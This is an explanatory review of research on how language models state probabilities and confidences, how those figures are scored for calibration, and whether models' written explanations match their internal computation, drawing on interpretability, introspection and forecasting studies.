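# Language models' explanations of the probabilities they state, and whether those explanations match the computation

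## What a stated probability is and what a faithful explanation of it would be

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues whatever text it receives. It can write a number such as "80%" when asked how likely something is, and it can write reasons for the number when asked for them. A *stated probability* is any probability that a model writes in its output. A *stated confidence*, which many papers call verbal or verbalized confidence, is a stated probability that the model's own answer is correct. A *rationale* is the text a model writes, on request, to justify a number. People use the numbers to decide which answers to check, and they read the rationales to decide how far to trust the numbers. A rationale helps with that only if it is related to how the model produced the number. A model can write a sensible-sounding rationale for almost any number,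 so the rationale alone is not evidence that the two are related.

### A written percentage and a token probability

Models work on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token; sampling draws one at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. The chosen token joins the text and the computation runs again. A whole phrase therefore has a probability too, the product of its successive token probabilities, as the glossary of *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) sets out:

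P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ | context) = P(w₁ | context) × P(w₂ | context, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | context, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Papers usually work with the logarithm of this figure, the *token log-probability*, which turns the product into a sum.

Suppose a model writes "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, and "80%" when asked how sure it is. This example involves three probabilities. The first is the probability the model gave the tokens of "Canberra", say 0.97. The second is the 80% it stated. The third is the probability it gave to the reply "80%", perhaps 0.4, with the rest spread over "90%", "75%" and other replies. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measures the third by asking for a confidence in a multiple-choice answer and reading off the probability of every reply from "0%" to "100%".

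Nothing in the generating procedure makes the 80% agree with the 0.97. *Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito et al., 2024) compared token probabilities with stated certainty over a wide range of tasks. Of the models analyzed, GPT-4 showed the closest agreement between the two, with an average rank correlation of 0.42, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation.

*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that log-probabilities apply to particular wordings of a claim. If a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low probability even when the model would make the claim every time. For example, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability between them (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*). A false statement can also have a high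 token probability. In "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", an example from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023), every word follows naturally from the words before it. The token probability therefore shouldn't be treated as the model's true confidence, or the written number as a bad copy of it.

A researcher can show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read the probability of the token "True". Kadavath and colleagues call this P(True). It is still a token probability, but it no longer depends much on how the answer is worded.

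Even when the answer is a single word, the probability a model gives that word may differ from the probability it would state for the event. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) gives an example in which someone blindly takes a marble from a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. When the next word was to be the marble's color, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%. Red is the correct pick for the likelier color, but the chance of drawing it is only just over 50%. The same model might well have written "about 50%" if asked for the chance in words.

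### Confidence in an answer and forecasts of events

If a model answers 897 to "What is 952 − 55?", the confidence it states is about that answer, but if it is asked "Will the central bank cut rates in March?", it might answer 70%, and the probability is itself the answer. The right confidence depends on which model is answering, because 90% may suit a model that is good at arithmetic and 20% one that is not, whereas a forecast is about the same event whichever model makes it. A bare forecast also has no separate answer whose token probability could be compared with it, so a comparison with something inside the model would have to use some other quantity.

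Open-ended forecasting questions combine the two kinds of probability. Asked who will win an election, a model names a candidate and states its confidence in that answer, which is also its probability that the candidate will win. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) records each such prediction as an answer, a confidence and an outcome of 0 or 1.

The meaning of a stated confidence also depends on where in the text it appears. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the chance that the model will solve a problem, given only the prompt, from the chance that a particular answer is correct, given the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. If a model solves a problem in four attempts out of ten, the right figure before an attempt is 40%. After the attempt, a perfect judge would give 100% to a correct solution and 0% to a wrong one.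 A model that states 40% both times is right before the attempt, but its second figure doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. In practice, the gain from waiting seems modest. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence before and after answering on 1,800 samples per domain and found the later figure better calibrated in nearly all settings, though usually not by much.

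### Four ways to obtain a number with an explanation

In the models discussed here, the computation at each position in the text can use earlier tokens but not later ones. The order in which a prompt asks for a probability and its explanation therefore determines which one could have caused the other.

A model can state a probability first and then explain it, an order that the survey chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls predict-then-explain. The rationale cannot have caused the number, because the model wrote the rationale afterward. The model did have the number in its context by then, so the number can influence the reasons it gives. If sampling had drawn "60%" instead of "80%", the model would have written its reasons with 60% in context. The rationale may still name the right factors, but only as an after-the-fact report.

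When the **reasons come first**, the model writes its explanation, or a longer *reasoning trace* (the text that a model writes before its final answer, also called a chain of thought), and then the number. Xiong and colleagues, for example, prompt the model to analyze the question step by step and then give an answer and a confidence. Forecasting prompts can take this form too. The model computes the number from text that now includes the reasons, so they can influence it, but the question alone may already have determined the number. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) compared both orders on classification tasks and found that explaining first did not improve measured faithfulness, perhaps because the models did not need to reason in advance to do those tasks. The result may differ for long reasoning on hard questions.

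A researcher can ask for the model's confidence in a separate prompt after it has answered. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model the question and its previous answer, offers ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and forbids reasoning. This method is attractive because the stated confidence cannot have affected the answer. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) notes that its own follow-up prompt also leaves the original reasoning and answer unchanged.

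If a later request repeats the earlier text token for token, it recreates the internal state the model was in when it answered. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is because a model's internal state at a position is a function of the preceding tokens. A fresh session that rewords the question or presents the answer as a "possible answer" does not recreate that state. Xiong and colleagues have a prompt of this kind, in which they ask for concise reasoning before the confidence. That reasoning may cause the confidence, but it can't have caused the answer because the answer was already given.

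**A confidence for each step.** Xiong and colleagues also ask a model to break a problem into steps, give a confidence in each, and then answer. They multiply the step confidences to get an overall figure, so five steps at 95% give 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The product is the probability that all the steps are right only if each number means "correct, given that the earlier steps were". Even then, a model can get a step wrong and still reach the right answer. Causes are harder to trace than in the other orders, because every step and every percentage can influence all the later ones. For example, a low number at step two might prompt more care at step three. Low numbers seem to be rare in practice, though. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2023) used a similar prompt on mathematical and commonsense questions and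 got mostly very high confidences.

### Three questions about the same number

Researchers can test whether a stated probability is accurate, whether it matches an *internal signal*, and whether the explanation given with it names what caused it. An internal signal is information about how likely an answer is to be correct that researchers can read from the model's token probabilities or inner workings. Passing one of these tests is weak evidence of passing the others.

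A model that writes 70% after every trivia answer, and gets 70% of them right, is perfectly calibrated because its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. But if its internal signal is strong for some answers and weak for others, the constant 70% matches that signal for almost none of them. Lin and colleagues raise a related possibility, that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person while misrepresenting its own internal state. A stated probability can also fit the model's own distribution of answers when the answer is wrong. For example, a model that has picked up a common misconception may give the same wrong answer in nine samples out of ten and state 90%.

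Tanneru and colleagues print a useful example of an explanation, though they do not discuss it in this light. The problem is to find how many peaches Steven has if Jake has 17, which is 11 fewer than Steven. The prompt asks for the importance of each word to the answer, with the scores adding up to 100. The reply printed below it gives "Jake" 20, "Steven" 20 and "peaches" 60, then the answer 28 with 100% confidence. The answer is right and the confidence is deserved, but the scores give no weight to 11 and 17, which any computation that works out the problem must use.

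The word "faithful" can mislead, because some papers use it to mean that the confidence a response expresses matches an internal signal. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), a response is faithful if the decisiveness of each assertion matches the model's intrinsic confidence in it. "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" could be faithful in this sense without containing an explanation.

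### Scoring the accuracy of stated probabilities

Nearly every experiment uses the same three scores. Suppose a model gives twenty answers. It states a 90% probability of being correct for ten of them, of which six are right, and 50% for the other ten, of which five are right.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A lower ECE means better calibration. The gaps here are 0.3 and 0, so ECE is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0 = 0.15.

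The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with correct coded as 1 and incorrect as 0. A lower score is again better. The six correct answers at 90% add 0.01 each, the four wrong ones add 0.81 each, and all ten answers at 50% add 0.25 each. The total is 0.06 + 3.24 + 2.50 = 5.80, and dividing by the twenty answers gives a score of 0.29. Most of the total comes from the four wrong answers at 90%.

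*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Sarfati and colleagues describe it as a bet that, if you draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, the correct one will have the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets that win, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 11 correct and 9 incorrect answers, which make 99 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 30 pairs and the same confidence in 49, so AUROC is (30 + 0.5 × 49) / 99, or about 0.55, barely better than chance.

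Any one of these scores can mislead when read alone. If the same model had written 55% for all twenty answers, its ECE would be zero, since it got eleven right, and its Brier score would improve to about 0.25. But its AUROC would fall to 0.5, because a constant gives no indication of which answers to check. Finlay and colleagues warn about this weakness of ECE. ECE figures from different papers are also not strictly comparable. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of predictions, while *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that squares the gaps.

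### Early history, 2022–2023

The first studies that asked models for their confidence used models that are now long out of date. In May 2022, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to write a confidence after its answers to arithmetic questions, using its past accuracy on each type of question as the training label. On new questions with several correct answers, the written confidences had a mean squared error of 0.22, compared with 0.37 for the answer's token probability. On multiplication and division, the token probability had the lower error, 0.10 compared with 0.16. Two months later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also introduced P(True) and trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before trying. In 2023, Tian and colleagues asked chat models trained on human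 feedback, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, to state their confidence. The stated confidences were typically better calibrated than the models' own answer probabilities, estimated from ten samples per question, and often had half the ECE. A month later, Xiong and colleagues reported less encouraging results. Stated confidences clustered between 80% and 100%, mostly in multiples of five, and were well above the accuracy of the answers.

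### Signals inside the model

Token probabilities are one possible internal signal, but they divide the probability of an answer among its paraphrases. *Semantic entropy* avoids this problem by measuring uncertainty over meanings. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample several answers to one question and group those that imply each other, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" count as one. They then compute the entropy over the groups, H = −Σ p(C) log p(C), where p(C) is the share of probability in group C. For ten samples, H is 0 if all mean Paris, about 0.33 (in natural logarithms) if nine mean Paris and one means Lyon, and 0.69 if the two cities are evenly split.

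Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings. Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time.

*Activations* are the numbers that a model computes at each layer and position as it processes text. A *probe* is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to read some property from these numbers without changing the model, such as whether the answer is correct. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses probes to estimate semantic entropy without sampling many answers.

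A successful probe shows that a model's activations carry information about a property, but not that the model's later computation uses that information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that this is because researchers train the probe after the model, on a different task. Much of the information in activations is incidental. For example, a probe for correctness might detect that a question contains long numbers, which does predict errors, even though the length of numbers has no effect on the model's stated confidence.

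Belinkov reviews experiments that give mixed evidence on whether models use the information that probes find. One group used a probe to adjust a model's activations, and the model's grammar improved on difficult examples, which suggests that it used the information. Another group removed properties from the activations and found that removing a property that was easy to probe could make little difference to the model's performance.

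Researchers therefore have to intervene on the activations to show that the model uses the information in them. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations, for instance one that separates high-confidence from low-confidence answers. If the stated confidence rises and falls with the amount added, then the direction has a causal effect on it when added at that layer and position. Adding a large enough amount can put the model in a state that it never reaches by itself, so researchers need to check that steered activations stay within the normal range.

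*Patching* replaces activations from one run with those from another. Kumaran and colleagues first overwrote the activations of the answer tokens with averages from other questions, which dropped the stated confidence to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at one position at a time. If restoring a position brings the confidence back, that position carried enough information to change the stated confidence, though it may be only one of several routes by which such information reaches the output.

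### What would make an explanation faithful

Under the usual definition, which *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) adopts, a faithful explanation accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, and an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for judging faithfulness by degree, since hardly any explanation would count as faithful under an all-or-nothing standard.

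The faithfulness of an explanation for a probability is naturally a matter of degree. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) gives each concept in a question two scores: the effect on the model's answer when the concept changes, and the effect implied by how often the model's explanations cite it. Faithfulness is the alignment between the two. For a forecast, the first score could be measured in percentage points. If deleting a poll from the prompt moves the forecast from 70% to 50%, and deleting a paragraph on the economy leaves it at 70%, then an explanation that cites the economy and omits the poll is unfaithful, even if it sounds reasonable.

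*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a looser standard, under which an explanation counts as faithful if reading it helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. This is closer to what most users want, but an explanation can meet the standard and still give the wrong cause. Suppose a model copies its election forecasts from betting odds in the prompt and explains them by saying that incumbents usually win. Because the odds usually favor incumbents, the explanation helps predict the next forecast. It stops helping if someone changes the odds but not the incumbent, so whether it counts as faithful depends on which similar questions the tester chooses.

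Under either definition, the tester rarely knows the process that the explanation should describe. Testers usually change the input and judge the explanation by how the output changes. This can show that the poll affected the forecast, but not how the model used it, and an explanation that cites the right evidence can still describe the wrong calculation.

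## Explanations checked against a computation that is already known

A model's explanation of a number can describe a *procedure*, meaning the steps the model supposedly took to reach that number, or a *disposition*, meaning a stable tendency that should show up across many forecasts. "I started from a base rate of 30% and moved it up because of the latest poll" describes a procedure, while "Polls count for more than economic news in my forecasts" describes a disposition. A researcher can check a disposition by analyzing many outputs statistically, but checking a procedure generally requires looking inside the model.

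Two studies from 2025 compared models' explanations with computations that the researchers could work out independently. Neither study involved probabilities. In one, researchers asked a model how it had added two numbers, and its description was mostly wrong. In the other, researchers asked models how much weight they gave to factors such as ceiling height when choosing a condo, and the models' reports were partly right.

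### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given 36 + 59, the model works along two paths at once. One path estimates the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5, much as if the model had memorized the addition table for single digits. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The model doesn't have to carry the 1, because the rough estimate already includes the ten from 6 + 9.

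The researchers asked the model for the sum in one word, then asked it to explain briefly how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers also traced how the model produced 95 in this longer conversation, and found the same features as when it was given the sum alone. The explanation is partly right, since adding 6 and 9 is a real step in the circuit. But the trace showed no carried 1 or separate sum of the tens, and the explanation leaves out the rough estimate.

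Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to many unrelated things. To trace the circuit, Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute network to reproduce the output of the model's neuron layers with 30 million *features*, units that are mostly inactive and often respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features affect each other and the answer, dropped the weak links and grouped related features by hand. This produced an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how the features contribute to one answer. Addition suits the method unusually well because the team could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot which sums activated each feature.

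The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The team tested it by suppressing groups of features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the tens digit of the right answer and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91, although the same logic would predict 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6. The model therefore seems to compute the last digit on a separate path, but the graph doesn't predict every result.

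The tracing takes as given the model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between positions in the text, so it can't explain how those patterns arose. The substitute model doesn't fully match the original, and the graph represents the differences as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues say that they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. A carrying step could in principle be in the part the graph misses, but the two traced paths already determine the answer without one.

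Other models add in other ways. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found circuits that each handle one digit position, which is closer to the column addition taught in school. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that represents numbers on several circles with different periods. When the model adds 8 and 6, the answer 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19 on the circle with period 5, and the circle with period 20 distinguishes them. A model that always gave the schoolbook description would, by luck, be closer to the truth with some of these mechanisms than with others.

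Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through whatever weight changes produce right answers, so its explanation need not match its computation. This account is plausible, but it is an inference from one exchange, since the graph traces how the model reached 95, not how it came to write about carrying. The format probably matters too. The model had to answer in one word, and if it had written out the carrying first, a similar description might have been true.

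### Preferences planted by fine-tuning

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made sure of the right answer by putting it there. They invented 100 agents, each with one type of decision to make: Macbeth chooses between condos, Thor between refrigerators. The options always differ on the same five attributes, and for each agent the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100. The agent picks the option with the higher weighted sum,

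score(option) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each x is the option's value on an attribute, scaled by that attribute's range. Suppose Macbeth's weight is +80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area. If condo A has the higher ceiling by half the range and the larger floor by a quarter of the range, and the two are otherwise equal, A comes out ahead by 40 − 10 = 30 points.

The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices for each agent, 5,000 in all. The training text contained the options and the choices but never the weights. The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices per agent and used logistic regression on those choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they showed a model two options and asked it to report how heavily it weighted each attribute, without giving its decision. They averaged ten such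 reports per agent.

The researchers fine-tuned the models a second time on examples of correct reports for half of the agents, then tested them on the other half. They used the planted weights as the correct answers, rather than the slightly different weights the models had learned, so that the training couldn't reward a model for reporting leftover common sense. Finally, they tested the models on 100 new agents for whom nobody had planted preferences.

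| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights inferred from choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported and inferred weights, after training on choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports by the original models, compared with the fine-tuned models' inferred weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Unplanted preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
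| Unplanted preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 is a long way from an accurate account. Squared, it comes to about 0.29, so the reports capture less than a third of the variation in the weights. For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues put the best correlation anyone has observed in people at about 0.80. (Whether training also helps models state their confidence is a separate matter, with its own experiments.)

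The weights are known in a weaker sense than the addition circuit, because a regression on choices shows only that the model behaves as if it were adding up weighted attributes, not that it performs that sum. The researchers also didn't ask the models how they combined the attributes.

### General knowledge as a rival explanation

Text about how people usually do things could explain why a model says it carries digits when adding, whatever circuit it uses, but it doesn't explain the results on the planted weights. No text records how Macbeth weighs ceiling height, and random weights are as likely to make him prefer low ceilings as high ones. A model that only described what is usual should score close to zero on these weights. The original models, which had the same general knowledge but no fine-tuning on the choices, did score close to zero. The fine-tuned models also couldn't have inferred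 the weights by looking back at their own choices, because the choices and the reports were in separate conversations.

These controls matter because a model that is guessing from the input can appear to have self-knowledge. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models seemed to predict labels derived from their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. Singh and colleagues nevertheless call the planted-weights study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind.

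The controls do not cover the last two rows of the table. With unplanted preferences, the model's weights are largely common sense, so a report based on common sense will track them. The improvement from training, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o, could reflect better access to the weights, or the model could have learned to turn the same general knowledge into better numbers on a scale from −100 to +100. Unfortunately, the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, and unplanted preferences are the ones a user would want explained.

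Later studies of ordinary, unplanted preferences have the same difficulty. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compared the reasons models gave for choosing hotels with the factors that influenced their choices. The rank correlations between the two ranged from 0.59 to 0.85. A hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the total influence, but models mentioned it in at most 0.7% of their reasons. Brand accounted for 2.0%, and one model mentioned it in 55% of its reasons. People explaining a booking readily cite the brand and hardly ever cite list order, so a model that gives the reasons people give would produce roughly this pattern.

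Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models such as GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B choose between drugs, policies or software tools and name the attribute that mattered most. An equation fitted to earlier choices predicted new ones 80.4% of the time, but the attribute the model named matched the most important one according to the equation only 61% of the time. Some of those mismatches may come from errors in the equation, which also mispredicted about a fifth of the choices. When the researchers swapped in an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of a label's border, the models almost never named it. This suggests that the explanations avoid gross errors, but a model could avoid those through common sense alone.

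### What kind of access

If the model can't get the planted weights from general knowledge, fine-tuning must have given it some information about them that it can put into words. This doesn't show that the model observes itself deciding. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test for this, and that training on the choices may simply have created a tendency to give the right report as a side effect.

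Two members of the team later named this problem "causal bypassing". *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes how it arises in experiments that fine-tune a model to change its disposition and then check whether its report changes too. The experimenter hopes that the training changed the disposition and the disposition changed the report, but the training may have changed each separately. For example, a model fine-tuned on risky bets might learn to choose them and, by another route, to describe itself as risk-seeking. Its report would then be accurate without depending on the disposition, and it might be wrong in a situation unlike the training.

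*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that risk-seeking models describe themselves as risk-seeking even when they have learned only a single steering direction. The paper takes this as a sign of an introspective mechanism. But the result fits equally well with bypassing, because a direction that represents risk could influence the choices and the self-description independently.

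The difference between a disposition and a procedure helps to explain the two results. Macbeth's weights are the same in every conversation, so the model can store something about them during training and retrieve it when asked. Singh and colleagues point out that the study tests stable traits, which a model could report from a stored fact about itself. How the model got 95 is a fact about one computation. To report it, the model would have to use traces of that computation, but it can instead repeat a textbook description from its training text. This explanation is still a conjecture, since the two studies used different models and only one involved fine-tuning. A fairer comparison would plant an unusual procedure with no textbook description in a model, then ask the model to describe it.

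More generally, researchers have not settled whether models have *privileged access*, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a model's own explanations helped predict its behavior better than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, citing two studies. Binder and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on the first one's behavior. Song and colleagues found that models' judgments about grammar matched their own token probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that models predict their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their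 word choices are, no better than they predict another model's.

### Looking for the shared cause

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the planted-weights experiment on open models, whose internals they could examine. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on choices alone. All sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, could report the planted preferences with any success. Even that model acted on the preferences quite reliably before it could report them accurately. At an early checkpoint in a tuned run, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the planted weights, while its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. Later the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

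The change between the two checkpoints seems to be in where the model stores the preference. When the researchers removed the trained weights layer by layer, the later checkpoint responded five or six layers earlier than the first one. They then trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in the 14-billion-parameter model, which had failed to report its preferences. Its reports became much more accurate. Training only the late layers did not have this effect. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the mechanism that puts things into words can use a preference only if the preference is available early enough in the computation.

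The researchers also tested directly whether the reports bypassed the stored preference behind the choices. If both depend on that preference, choosing and reporting should rely on the same trained weights. The researchers trained 32 pairs of small add-ons, each pair on one new character, so that one member reported accurately and the other did not. They scored how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two sets of scores. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the add-on on the other task. The accurate reporters needed an eighth to a twelfth as many parts as the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

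This is the best evidence so far that some reports and choices have a common cause, but the two groups differed in more than accuracy, because all the accurate add-ons were on the late checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones were on the early checkpoint. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was only about 0.20 across 100 characters within a single checkpoint. The two groups' scores also overlap, and Atkinson and colleagues say that the method distinguishes populations, not individual models. An accurate reporter with a low score might be what they call a correct confabulator, a model whose report is right for reasons unconnected with its choices.

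## How forecasting systems are asked to justify a probability

Researchers could check a model's account of 36 + 59 because they could trace the computation, and they could check Macbeth's reported preferences because they had set those preferences themselves. Nobody can yet check a model's explanation of an election or share price forecast in either way. Most work on forecasting rationales therefore examines what is easier to observe, such as whether asking for reasons makes forecasts more accurate and whether the reasons fit the stated probability.

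### Ways of asking for reasons

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared 38 prompts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They used a control prompt to ask only for a probability, in the format "Forecast: X%". The others added to or changed this wording, and many included a request for reasons in a particular form. The table lists seven of them, with the estimated change in Brier score from the control. A negative change is an improvement.

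| What the prompt asks for | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| In how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.011 |
| The historical frequency of similar events, then an adjustment for this case | −0.011 |
| A list of reasons for and against | −0.009 |
| A dialogue between Alex, who believes the answer is yes, and Morgan, who argues for no | +0.009 |
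| A prior probability, updated after each new piece of information | +0.030 |
| Five candidate answers with reasons, then a choice among them | +0.033 |

The team put 100 yes-or-no questions to four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. In the main analysis, only the last two prompts in the table differed reliably from the control, and both made the forecasts worse. A simpler analysis also found small gains for three prompts, including the two about the frequency of similar events. A second study tried longer prompts and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. None of the longer prompts reliably helped, and one made the forecasts worse in the main analysis. That prompt, written by superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), asked for the odds of the event under several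 related assumptions.

Forecasts made with the prompt for updating a prior were an average of 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the control. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the reasoning behind it. Current models may do better.

The effects on single questions varied a good deal around these averages. With the step-by-step prompt, the difference from the control's Brier score had a standard deviation of 0.128. For comparison, moving a forecast from 50% to 60% on an event that doesn't happen adds 0.11 to the score. Much of this variation may come from changing the wording at all, rather than from the written reasoning, because a prompt that only added "This is very important to my career" gave a standard deviation of 0.091.

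### A short rationale beside the number

Some systems require less explanation. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that takes its questions from Kalshi, a prediction market. People on Kalshi trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price serves as a probability. Each model gets the same news summaries and market prices, and returns a probability for every outcome with a short rationale. Only the probabilities count toward its forecasting score.

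Yang and colleagues print two models' replies about a soccer match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal in June 2025. The market put Madrid's chance of winning at about 74%. GPT-4o put it at 70% and raised the chance of a draw, citing Madrid's lineup problems and new coach. Gemini 2.5 Flash put it at 79%, mentioning the same problems but saying they mattered less than the injury to Al Hilal's top scorer. Each rationale is consistent with the model's estimate, but neither explains why the estimate differs from the market's by about five points rather than two or ten.

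Asking for more structured reasoning made little difference here too. Across twelve model configurations, the change in Brier score ranged from −0.019 to +0.014. Yang and colleagues concluded that the longer prompt mainly produces a structured summary. They may be right, but similar average accuracy doesn't prove it, because some forecasts could improve while others get worse.

### A base probability and named factors

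Ordinary forecasting reports usually don't show how the reasons lead to the number. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuditForecast, which is designed to make this step explicit. It consists of instructions and a fixed output format for an agent, here a language model that can search the web and run code.

The agent first derives a *base probability*, p₀, from an explicit quantitative model if one suits the question. It then looks for factors that the base probability leaves out. For each factor it has to record the evidence, explain why p₀ doesn't already include it, and give a multiplier for the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so the calculation is

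o₀ = p₀ / (1 − p₀)

o = o₀ × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

p = o / (1 + o)

The likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the event, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

Suppose the base rate is 20%, which gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and two factors multiply the odds by 2 and 1.5. The final odds are 0.25 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.75, and the forecast is 0.75 / 1.75, or 43%. Unlike adding percentage points, multiplying odds always keeps the result between 0 and 100%. The same multiplier also changes the probability less near the extremes. Doubling the odds raises 50% to 67%, but 2% only to about 4%.

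The multiplication follows from Bayes' rule if the factors are independent once the outcome is fixed. If both factors in the example come from the same piece of news, the calculation counts it twice, and the right odds might be nearer 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, a probability of 33%. AuditForecast therefore has the agent merge factors that share a cause.

Cao and colleagues show how this works for the question of whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on May 19, 2026. The agent found an overnight price of $296.71 and estimated that the price typically moves by 1.53% in a day. It assumed no upward or downward trend, which gave a base probability of 23.6%, or odds of 0.308. It then applied three multipliers:

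- 0.85 for weak stock-index futures overnight
- 0.78 because the shares had repeatedly passed $300 during the day but usually closed below it
- 1.12 for strong earnings and a share buyback

The result was odds of 0.229 and a forecast of 19%. The shares did not close above $300.

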